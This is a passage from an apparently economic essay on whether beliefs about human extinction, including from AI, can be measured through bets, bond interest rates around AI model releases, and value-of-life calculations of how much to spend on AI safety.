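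Bets on survival are no better. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in extinction should be willing to pay almost £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if humanity survives, as long as they could not have used the money in the meantime. If humanity dies out, the pound they lose would have been useless to them anyway.

Baccelli discusses a close parallel that the economist Robert Aumann first sketched in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice is the best-known modern version of the betting approach. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks her chances are, so a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. Mr Smith thinks the chances are even, but nothing will matter to him if she dies, so he won't pay anything for a bet that pays out only in that case. The decision theorist concludes that he is sure she will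 live, and she may agree to the operation as a result.

The problem would be easier to spot if his wife's death instead made Mr Smith more cautious about money, because his bets could then contradict each other. With Baccelli's figures, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event in which his wife lives than on her death if the prize is $100, but he would rather bet on her death if the prize is $9. The devastated Mr Smith's choices obey all of Savage's rules, so nothing in them shows that they are misleading. The same is true of someone who refuses to bet on extinction.

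Savage's answer was to describe the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" count as different prizes. But his theory requires people to have preferences about every combination of prizes and outcomes, including a bet that pays "$50 and she has lived" if she dies. For extinction, they would have to value a prize of "$50 and humanity has survived" that they receive when everyone is dead. Savage admitted to Aumann, in a letter Tsakas quotes, that this was a serious difficulty, but he chose to put up with it until somebody found a better approach.

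### Betting on something else

Tsakas proposes having people bet on a proxy, something connected with the outcome they care about. In the main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Her insurance choices would fit a 90% chance of recovery if money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, but she would presumably enjoy money far more if he were well.

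The husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife doesn't know which he got, and she bets on that. One set of bets counts only if he recovers, and another only if he does not. Once she knows how his health has turned out, she doesn't care what he took, so within each set a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo. Suppose her bets show that she thinks it 80% likely that he had the drug if he recovers, and 40% likely if he stays paralysed. If r is her overall credence in his recovery, then

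0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. A fifth of those recoveries, or 0.05, come with the placebo. Since the chance of a placebo is 0.5, she must think he has a 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% chance of recovering without the drug, which is also what she believed before the trial came along. Both this figure and her insurance choices make sense if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well.

Tsakas argues that one can almost always find or construct a suitable proxy. But the wife still has some use for money if her husband stays paralysed. With extinction, one set of bets would count only if everyone died, so nobody would have a reason to choose those bets carefully. Tsakas's main proof assumes that no outcome makes every prize worthless, and the adjusted version excludes such outcomes.

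Bets that pay only survivors would sometimes be enough to show what a person believes about extinction. Suppose a fair coin secretly decides whether a collider will run tomorrow, and a run is the only thing that could destroy the world that day. One ticket pays £1 if the collider runs and humanity survives, and another pays £1 if it does not run. Someone who thinks a run has a 10% chance of killing everyone should value the first ticket at 90% of the second, assuming that survivors find a pound equally useful either way. No ticket has to cover the case where humanity dies out, because everyone knows that the collider must have run in that case.

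This works only if one side of the coin is known to be safe. Suppose the coin instead determines whether people adopt a safety measure that reduces the danger without removing it. Someone who thinks the measure would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would trade at almost the same prices as someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 50.5% to 50%. In both cases, the chance of survival without the measure is about 99% of the chance with it. An observer could tell from these prices only that both people put the risk without the measure at 1% or more.

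It is hard to think of a coin toss that would remove all danger from AI or nuclear weapons. Even for a collider, testing for a credence of one in a billion would require prices accurate to about one part in a billion.

### Paying to change the risk

People also reveal something about their beliefs when they try to make an outcome more or less likely. The economist Jacques Drèze describes a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. Bets alone cannot show how likely the sailor thinks the boat is to lose its mast, because they depend on that probability multiplied by the value of money in that outcome. But the sailor can take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast before deciding. Each option changes the probabilities but not the value of money in each outcome, so the sailor's preferences between bets under the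 different options give an observer extra equations for separating the two.

With enough equations, the observer can separate probability from value. In the example, which has three possible outcomes (no storm, a storm with minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast), the observer needs both the crew and the forecast to do this. Drèze admits that the conditions for a complete separation are unlikely to hold in many situations, perhaps most.

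Extra equations of this kind don't solve the problem for extinction, because changing the chance of extinction doesn't make a prize any more useful afterwards. An observer can still look at what people give up to reduce the risk. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a project and would not have given a dollar more. They might value preventing extinction at $10 million and think the project lowers its chance by 1 in 10,000, or value it at $1 billion and think the project lowers the chance by 1 in a million. The donation depends on how much they think the project changes the risk, not on how high they think the risk is. Someone who thinks extinction is almost inevitable might give nothing, because they expect nothing to help.

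Baccelli (2019) argues that being able to influence an event is not generally enough to reveal a person's beliefs about it. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli adds that such influence is not always necessary. Some people judge each bet by the least favourable of several probabilities, and under certain assumptions their choices reveal more about their beliefs than those of someone who maximises expected value. But this argument holds only if prizes matter in every outcome, and Baccelli acknowledges that these solutions make no significant progress otherwise.

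### Comparing extinction with a lottery

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, suggest using hypothetical preferences when people cannot influence an event. Mr Smith could say whether he prefers "$100 and she has lived" or "$0 and she has died", and then compare lotteries between such outcomes with stated probabilities. His answers would show how much money is worth to him in each case, and the observer could divide that out of his bets. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices" because nobody could offer them.

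Asking someone whether they prefer "$100 and everyone is dead" to "$0 and everyone is dead" can at least help explain why they refuse to bet on extinction. If they have no preference, their refusal doesn't suggest that they expect humanity to survive. But their credence remains unknown, because calculating it would require dividing by the difference in value between the two outcomes, which is zero for them.

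A simpler method is to compare extinction with a lottery whose odds everyone knows. An interviewer describes a bag of 100 balls, one of them red, and asks someone whether drawing the red ball is more or less likely than human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then changes the number of red balls until the person thinks the two are equally likely. Offering a prize would distort the comparison. Given a choice between £100 if a red ball comes out and £100 if humanity dies out, everyone should choose the bag, even if only one ball in a million is red, because nobody could collect the prize after extinction.

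Without a prize, the comparison does not depend on what money is worth, but people still have to answer honestly and with some care. The examples they see may also influence their answers, as in the survey where the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The interviewer can check for this by starting once with a bag of almost all red balls and once with a bag that has hardly any. If the person settles on very different numbers, neither answer is very reliable.

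### Does a credence need a bet?

If a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would trade a bet on it, then everyone who has no use for money after extinction gives extinction a probability of zero. That would include Greg Colbourn, who thought there was roughly an even chance that everyone would be dead within four years. Someone could keep the definition by requiring a prize that is worth the same whether or not humanity survives. But no money paid afterwards meets that requirement, so a person's probability of extinction would be undefined.

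On another view, bets only measure credences. *Probabilism*, a textbook chapter, compares degrees of belief with physical quantities such as mass, which astronauts still have in orbit even though a balance does not work there. On this view, people can have credences about extinction that ordinary bets cannot measure, and observers have to rely on other evidence, such as what people say and how they live. The chapter also describes a middle position, on which having a credence consists partly in being disposed to make certain choices, given what one wants. Colbourn's belief could then show in the prepaid bet and in the decision to support PauseAI, even though no ordinary bet on extinction would reveal it.

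Thomas's example of Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars is a good reason to reject de Finetti's definition of credence. Both have the same evidence about the danger to humanity and reason in the same way. Jill can bet on human extinction with other Martians and spend the winnings, so she has a credence under the definition. It would be very odd if Jack had none just because he lives on Earth.

A person who is sure that humanity will survive and one who is terrified that it will not both refuse the extinction ticket, but their states of mind differ. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can fit all the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and one of its cases is state-dependent utility.

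A credence in extinction is tied to other credences that people can test, so it is more than an expression of mood, even if nobody can score it or bet on it. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of an engineered pandemic this century, and a 10% chance that such a pandemic would kill everyone, is committed to at least a 2% chance of extinction. If they say 0.1%, their estimates are inconsistent. If new evidence halves their estimate of the chance of a pandemic, the 2% minimum should fall to 1%.

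The sceptic has a better case about precision. These connections may rule out 0.1% without settling whether someone's credence is 2% or 3%. When the interviewer asks the person to choose between two red balls and three, they may have no answer. If they were betting on rain, they would at least have a reason to make up their mind, because a careless price could cost them money.

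## Do interest rates show what investors believe about extinction?

A ticket that pays only after extinction is worthless to everyone, so its price can't be used to estimate the risk. Interest rates on bonds are more promising evidence. Someone who buys a 30-year bond gives up money they could spend today, and they benefit from the repayment only if they are still alive to use it. If enough investors doubted they would live that long, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Some economists therefore study interest rates for signs of what investors expect, especially from AI.

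### Why the risk of dying raises interest rates

Suppose a household can either spend £1 today or save it and receive £(1 + r) next year, where r is the real interest rate. Three things affect the choice:

- The household is impatient, so it divides the value of anything it will enjoy next year by 1 + ρ.
- There is a probability δ, the annual hazard, that everyone dies before next year.
- The household expects its spending to grow by a fraction g, and an extra pound matters less to people who already spend more. Economists often assume that the worth of an extra pound falls in proportion to spending raised to some power σ. If spending doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much when σ is 1 and a quarter as much when σ is 2.

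The household has saved the right amount when its last pound is worth the same spent or saved, which means that

1 = (1 + r)(1 − δ) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ]

For small numbers this is almost the same as

r ≈ ρ + δ + σg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who also proposed measuring beliefs with bets. The last term is growth multiplied by σ, which measures how strongly people want to smooth their spending over time.

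If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and σ is 1, the real interest rate is about 3% with no risk of extinction. An annual extinction risk of 1% raises it to about 4%. At that risk, humanity has a 26% chance of dying out within 30 years, and the price of a bond that pays £100 in 30 years falls by the same 26%, from about £41 to £30.

Investors who expect rapid growth push up interest rates just as investors who expect extinction do, because both have less reason to save. In this example, if expected growth rose from 2% to 5%, the interest rate would rise by three percentage points. It would rise by about as much if investors came to believe in an annual extinction risk of 3%, which implies a 60% chance of extinction within 30 years. An observer could not tell from the interest rate alone whether investors expected growth or extinction.

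### The argument from low rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule to argue that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, either by killing everyone or by raising economic growth to at least 30% a year. At 30% growth, the example above gives a real interest rate of 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever gone above 5%. They concluded that such AI was probably decades away. If markets were instead badly wrong, people who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

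The argument works only if interest rates follow expectations. In a November 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow and colleagues compared 10-year real rates with the growth that professional forecasters expected, using surveys from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in rates, so other factors matter more from year to year. But at that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 points to interest rates, which would be easy to see despite those other factors.

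A December 2024 version of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* concluded that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. The latest version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the paper finds higher medium-term real rates in countries and periods with higher expected and actual growth. The paper's appendix also lists theories in which faster growth would leave rates flat or lower them. In one, people care mainly about how their spending compares with everyone else's. In another, new products keep an extra pound valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that the threat of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

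There is much less evidence about extinction itself. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of how people respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But they don't show that people would react the same way to a threat to everyone, which most people find much harder to believe than a medical test.

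The evidence on fear of nuclear war, which might seem a closer comparison, is confusing. Chow and colleagues cited studies in their original essay in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, but their November 2023 paper described Cold War surveys as linking that fear with higher saving.

In theory, fear of disaster could raise or lower interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect extinction but more reason to save for a disaster they might survive. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's spending but leaves bonds intact. If σ is 2, an extra pound would be worth four times as much afterwards, so people would save more and the real rate would fall by about three points. A 1 in 300 annual chance of such a disaster would therefore cancel the effect of a 1% annual chance of extinction. Interest rates could stay flat while investors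 became more worried about both risks.

### How much danger a low rate leaves room for

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75% by the end of March 2026, its highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought this was still too low for investors to strongly expect 30% growth in the near future. Growth of 5% would also be astounding, but he said it would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably pushes rates up regardless of what investors believe about the distant future.

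We can infer less about extinction from the same rate. If investors were perfectly patient and expected no growth, the whole 2.75% could reflect the annual risk of extinction they perceive, which would mean a 57% chance within 30 years. If impatience and growth account for one percentage point each, the remaining 0.75% still means a 20% chance over the same period.

Even these are not firm upper limits, because the simple rule leaves out forces that lower interest rates. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Under the rule, impatience of 1% and growth of 1% should have produced a rate of 2% even without any risk of extinction, so other forces must have lowered the rate by more than four percentage points.

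Uncertainty about growth is one such force, since people save in case the future turns out worse than they expect. The standard version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting σ²/2 times the variance of growth from the interest rate. Suppose σ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3%. That should add two points to the interest rate. But if AI also makes growth less predictable, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the uncertainty takes those two points off.

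Most estimates of extinction risk would have only a tiny effect on interest rates. The table assumes that all investors share the same estimate and treat the risk as evenly spread over the period.

| Belief | Percentage points added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.01 |
| 6% chance of extinction by 2100 (experts, 2022) | 0.08 |
| 26% chance of extinction within 30 years | 1 |
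| 50% chance of extinction in just under four years (Greg Colbourn, 2024) | about 20 |

The superforecasters and the experts differ by about 0.07 points, while real rates have moved by several points since 2020. Interest rates may therefore be able to show that investors as a group don't share Colbourn's view, but they cannot settle the disagreement in the 2022 tournament.

### Why only prices across time can carry the signal

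Andrews and Farboodi show that investors' beliefs about extinction risk cannot be inferred by comparing the prices of two assets, such as a share and a bond, if both pay out on the same date.

Let p be the probability that humanity dies out before that date. Any payment is worthless to investors if they are dead, so today's price of an asset is (1 − p) times what it would be worth if survival were certain. Call the values with certain survival A and B. The ratio of the two prices is

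(1 − p)A / (1 − p)B = A / B

and p has disappeared. If two assets that pay in 30 years would cost £41 and £20 with no danger, a 26% chance of extinction lowers their prices to about £30 and £15. The first still costs about twice as much as the second. This is the market's version of the problem of state-dependent utility.

Extinction risk does change the relative prices of payments on different dates, because humanity has to survive longer to enjoy the later one. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the price of a bond that pays £100 in ten years falls from about £74 to £67, while the price of a 30-year bond falls from £41 to £30. The ten-year bond then costs 2.2 times as much as the 30-year bond, up from 1.8 times. Only a comparison between dates can reveal the risk, and interest rates provide one. A prepaid bet works for the same reason, since one side pays now and the other pays later.

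The cancellation also applies to a future so rich that nobody needs money. An extra pound would be worthless then, as it would be after extinction, so the prices of safe bonds can't be used to tell the two possibilities apart.

### What happened when companies released new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates moved when investors learned something new about AI. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT. Around each date they tracked the yields on US government bonds, meaning the annual return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it pays out. In the July 2026 version of their paper, yields fell around the releases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some lengths of bond. They were still lower six weeks later.

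If investors had come to expect either faster growth or doom, the Ramsey rule says that yields should have risen.

Many things move bond prices, and 30 dates is a small sample, so the fall could have been a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked this in two main ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test does not assume that companies choose their release dates independently, but it had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

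They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing such a large movement in bonds if the releases had no effect, corrected for testing many kinds of bond at once.

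| Test | All releases, 15 trading days either side | All releases, 30 days | Good news, 15 days | Good news, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.120 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and the good news, and weaker elsewhere. A third test compared the size of the change in the forecast with the size of the change in yields, and found a clear link over 15 days but none over 30. Yields did not change significantly around the bad news. Their fall around the good news remained after leaving out any one, two or three of the dates, although leaving out certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could easily have moved bond prices by itself.

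To test whether a change in the probability of extinction could explain everything, they compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay on the same dates. By their result about price ratios, extinction cancels out of the ratio of the two prices. For bonds of nine years or longer, that ratio moved by more than chance would readily explain, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well. The direction of the change suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the long run.

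Andrews and Farboodi then used a simple economic model to calculate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the fall in yields. The average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lower the annual probability of an extreme outcome (an existential disaster or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points, or do some of both. The second figure is twice the first because the model sets σ at 2, so a one-point change in expected growth affects interest rates twice as much as a one-point change in that probability.

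These numbers are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, the annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start at 2.93% a year or higher, unless their estimates rose again between releases. At 3% a year, doom or utopia is more likely than not within 25 years. That would be a strange belief for investors to hold in late 2022, when the 30-year real rate was only about 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they look for other explanations.

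### Other reasons for yields to fall

AI may make some people richer and others poorer. If the profits go to shareholders, people who mainly hold safe bonds may expect to have less to spend, so they save more and yields fall. In Caleb Maresca's model of this, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2023, arguing that the richest investors have the most influence on interest rates and would want to save less if they expected to become far richer. Their argument depends on the people who gain from AI also being the ones who set the price of safe bonds, which is not the case in Maresca's model.

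The economist Ricardo Caballero instead suggests a savings glut, which doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so when AI makes them wealthier, they put more money into safe assets.

A third explanation is that AI makes the US government more likely to be able to pay its debts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) start from official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, and they calculate that an extra 0.1 points a year would raise the value of the existing debt by $1.3 trillion. Bond prices would go up and yields would go down, even if the underlying safe interest rate rose.

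Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which did not change consistently around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell around good news, but good news about AI might make companies safer borrowers too, so the fall in yields doesn't rule the explanation out.

None of the three explains the lack of a rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were not bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the supposedly bad releases and 1.3 points around the good ones.

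### Open and closed models

The companies in that study mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Other companies release open models by publishing the numerical weights, which anyone can download and modify. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. The average effect across both groups was close to zero.

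Reading these movements as beliefs about extinction means supposing that investors think open models are more dangerous and that each closed release makes the world safer, or at least makes a utopia less likely. Some people concerned about AI do think open models are more dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards. Björkegren mentions a more ordinary explanation, that open models encourage many more firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would push interest rates up. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different economic news. The models' capability made no consistent difference, which would be surprising if investors were reacting to the power of the technology itself.

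### Would investors act on a fear of extinction?

The Ramsey rule may describe what sensible savers should do, but critics of the 2023 essay doubted that people who expect doom really borrow and spend. One compared them to a losing card player who plays for the one draw that could still win. Someone who fears extinction might plan for the future in which it doesn't happen, because that is the only future in which their savings matter. The comparison is imperfect, because savers can also enjoy their money now. But the change the rule implies is small enough to go unnoticed. If interest rates stayed the same, a person with σ at 1 who came to believe in a 1% annual hazard should plan for their spending to grow by one percentage point less each year, and few households plan that carefully.

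A worried minority would also have little influence on interest rates. Chow and colleagues describe prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people who own 1% of all wealth believed there was a 10% chance of extinction each year, and everyone else believed there was no chance, the average would be 0.1% and the interest rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. If the worried people spent their savings because of this belief, they would own less each year, so their view would have less weight in the average.

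Professional traders could make up for this if they had a reason to. A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and profit by buying it back after its price falls. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value. But as with a bet on falling share prices, a trader who is right about extinction earns nothing unless other people become worried early enough. Fund managers have even less reason to try, because they could lose their jobs if they are wrong and would not survive to benefit from being right.

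Low interest rates may mean only that most investors have never thought about the risk of extinction, since traders have so little to gain by correcting them. By contrast, a trader who correctly expects growth of 10% a year will be alive to collect, and will probably still have some use for the money. Low rates are therefore better evidence that growth is not about to accelerate sharply than that extinction is unlikely.

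## What does expected value recommend if only people alive today count?

Governments routinely put a price on small risks of death. Before building a crash barrier, for example, officials compare its cost with the value of the lives it will probably save. Some economists have applied the same method to extinction, counting only the deaths of people alive today.

### The value of a statistical life

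Suppose 100,000 people each face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $142 to avoid it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the value for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it each year in line with prices and real incomes.

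Economists often estimate this value from wages. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers because they face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, this implies a value of $10 million per death. Wages differ for many other reasons, so the estimates vary widely. They also apply only to small risks, since few people would accept certain death for $10 million.

### Jones's calculation

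In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. He values a life at a round $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so they could reasonably pay it over a long period. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

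The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. They should pay at most $10,000 for a programme that removes only a tenth of it.

Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that a rich country can make such a sacrifice, though Jones admits there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount.

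### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who chooses what share of their income to spend on safety over the next ten years. At the end of that time the catastrophe either happens or does not. Spending more lowers the risk but leaves less to live on in the meantime. The main version of the model makes these assumptions:

- With no spending on safety, the risk is 1%.
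- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and another year's GDP would remove half of what was left.
- The rest of a person's life is worth 180 times what they consume in a year. This falls to about 120 times by the end of the ten years, because they have fewer years left and care slightly less about later ones.
- An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much.
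- Future generations count for nothing.

If people spend m years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is therefore 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^m. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth in total, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, such as a risk from 0 to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was low and spending would have done little to reduce it. Jones repeats the conclusion about 1% of GDP in the summary of the published chapter.

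The spending recommended in the March 2025 draft looks too high under the model's own assumptions. Removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6% of GDP a year, yet the draft recommends spending 15.8% to remove two thirds of that risk. The last column of this table shows what each reduction in risk is worth at Jones's value of life.

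| Case | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year | Risk before and after | Worth of the reduction, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8 | 1% to 0.67% | 4.0 |
| Half the risk | 8.3 | 0.5% to 0.39% | 1.3 |
| Twice the risk | 23.2 | 2% to 1.20% | 9.6 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 1% to 0.93% | 0.9 |

This seems to happen because the equations use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost income to calculate the cost. If the person bears all ten years of cost, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the main version, so the best amount to spend is nothing. The same would be true in most of the random runs. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the best amount in the corrected model would be about 8% of GDP a year.

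The case for spending something does not depend on this model. Jones guesses at the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, whereas the first few million dollars may pay for the cheapest and most useful measures. By one estimate, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. At $10 million a life, the benefit to 340 million Americans alone would justify that spending if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 68 million. Nobody has measured whether it did, but that is a much smaller reduction than would be needed to justify spending a tenth of GDP.

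### Growth against risk

Safety can also mean giving up the benefits of a technology. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone as soon as it took control. They calculate the largest risk that a government acting for everyone should accept, assuming it discounts future wellbeing at 3% a year. This limit depends mostly on σ, which, as in the Ramsey rule, measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

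| σ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When σ is 1 or less, money can make people better off without limit, so rapid growth can make up for a large risk. When σ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people already near it have little to gain. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5 because most studies of individuals put σ above 1.

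How close people are to the ceiling also depends on the level of consumption below which life is assumed not to be worth living. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, so someone who spends $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on anything above $1 a year. With σ at 1.5, this person already has 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing. If the minimum were $500 a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6%.

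Growiec and Prettner also find that, with σ at 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so people would return to today's standard of living in about seven years.

Longer lives could justify larger risks than extra money can. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier paper by Jones, in which explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if σ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer. Extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. Someone who has 40 years left, would have 80 if AI went well, and values every year equally should accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. Counting only people alive today can therefore favour a reckless gamble,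 because without it they will all eventually die of other causes.

In Growiec and Prettner's main comparison, a world that avoids the AI takeover faces no risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stopping technological progress is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Suppose existing weapons pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until someone develops a reliable defence. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If faster progress produces the defence in 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If progress stops and the defence is never developed, the risk reaches 63% within a thousand years.

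Growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. The annual risk might rise as technology advances, then fall as people spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

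This argument is strongest for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separately discuss "transition risk", the danger of developing something new. If the danger comes from switching on a particular AI system, switching it on sooner does not reduce the danger and gives people less time to prepare. The extinction risk in Growiec and Prettner's calculation is of this kind, which explains much of the difference between the two papers.

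### From one person's death to everyone's

Jones assumes that extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Adrian Kent made a similar assumption when he counted 120 expected deaths from the Brookhaven collider. But a roofer who accepts a more dangerous job expects their family and friends to outlive them, and extinction would kill those people too. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that having children can partly or fully make up for a person's own risk of death, but not for the risk of extinction. If so, wages for dangerous work understate how much people would pay to avoid extinction.

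The same paper also concludes that people who face a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and have less incentive to prevent it. For example, removing the danger from AI is worth half as much if there is an even chance that something else will kill everyone before the benefit arrives.

Governments seem to value protection from extinction much less than Jones does. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimated the value of life implied by American spending on asteroid defence. On a generous estimate, the programme cost $3 billion and cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark for ten years ahead.

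That estimate includes asteroids big enough to destroy a city, treated as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark. But the low spending isn't good evidence that people care little about extinction. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not take on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries can rely on others to pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, because its risks are harder to estimate and a country that slows AI development gives up income.

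Prices based on small risks also can't simply be scaled up to large ones. A person might pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but at the same rate, avoiding a 50% chance would cost $5 million, which is more than most people have.

For smaller risks, the amount worth paying is proportional to the assumed probability. If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 0.38% risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median forecast, is worth $38,000 a person. Eliminating the AI experts' 3% risk is worth $300,000 a person. Both sums are too high if only people alive today count, because many of them will die of other causes before 2100.

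### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations assume that people can put a sensible number on the worst outcomes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed what can go wrong when they can't. The paper is about global warming, but its reasoning applies to any danger with no obvious limit on the damage.

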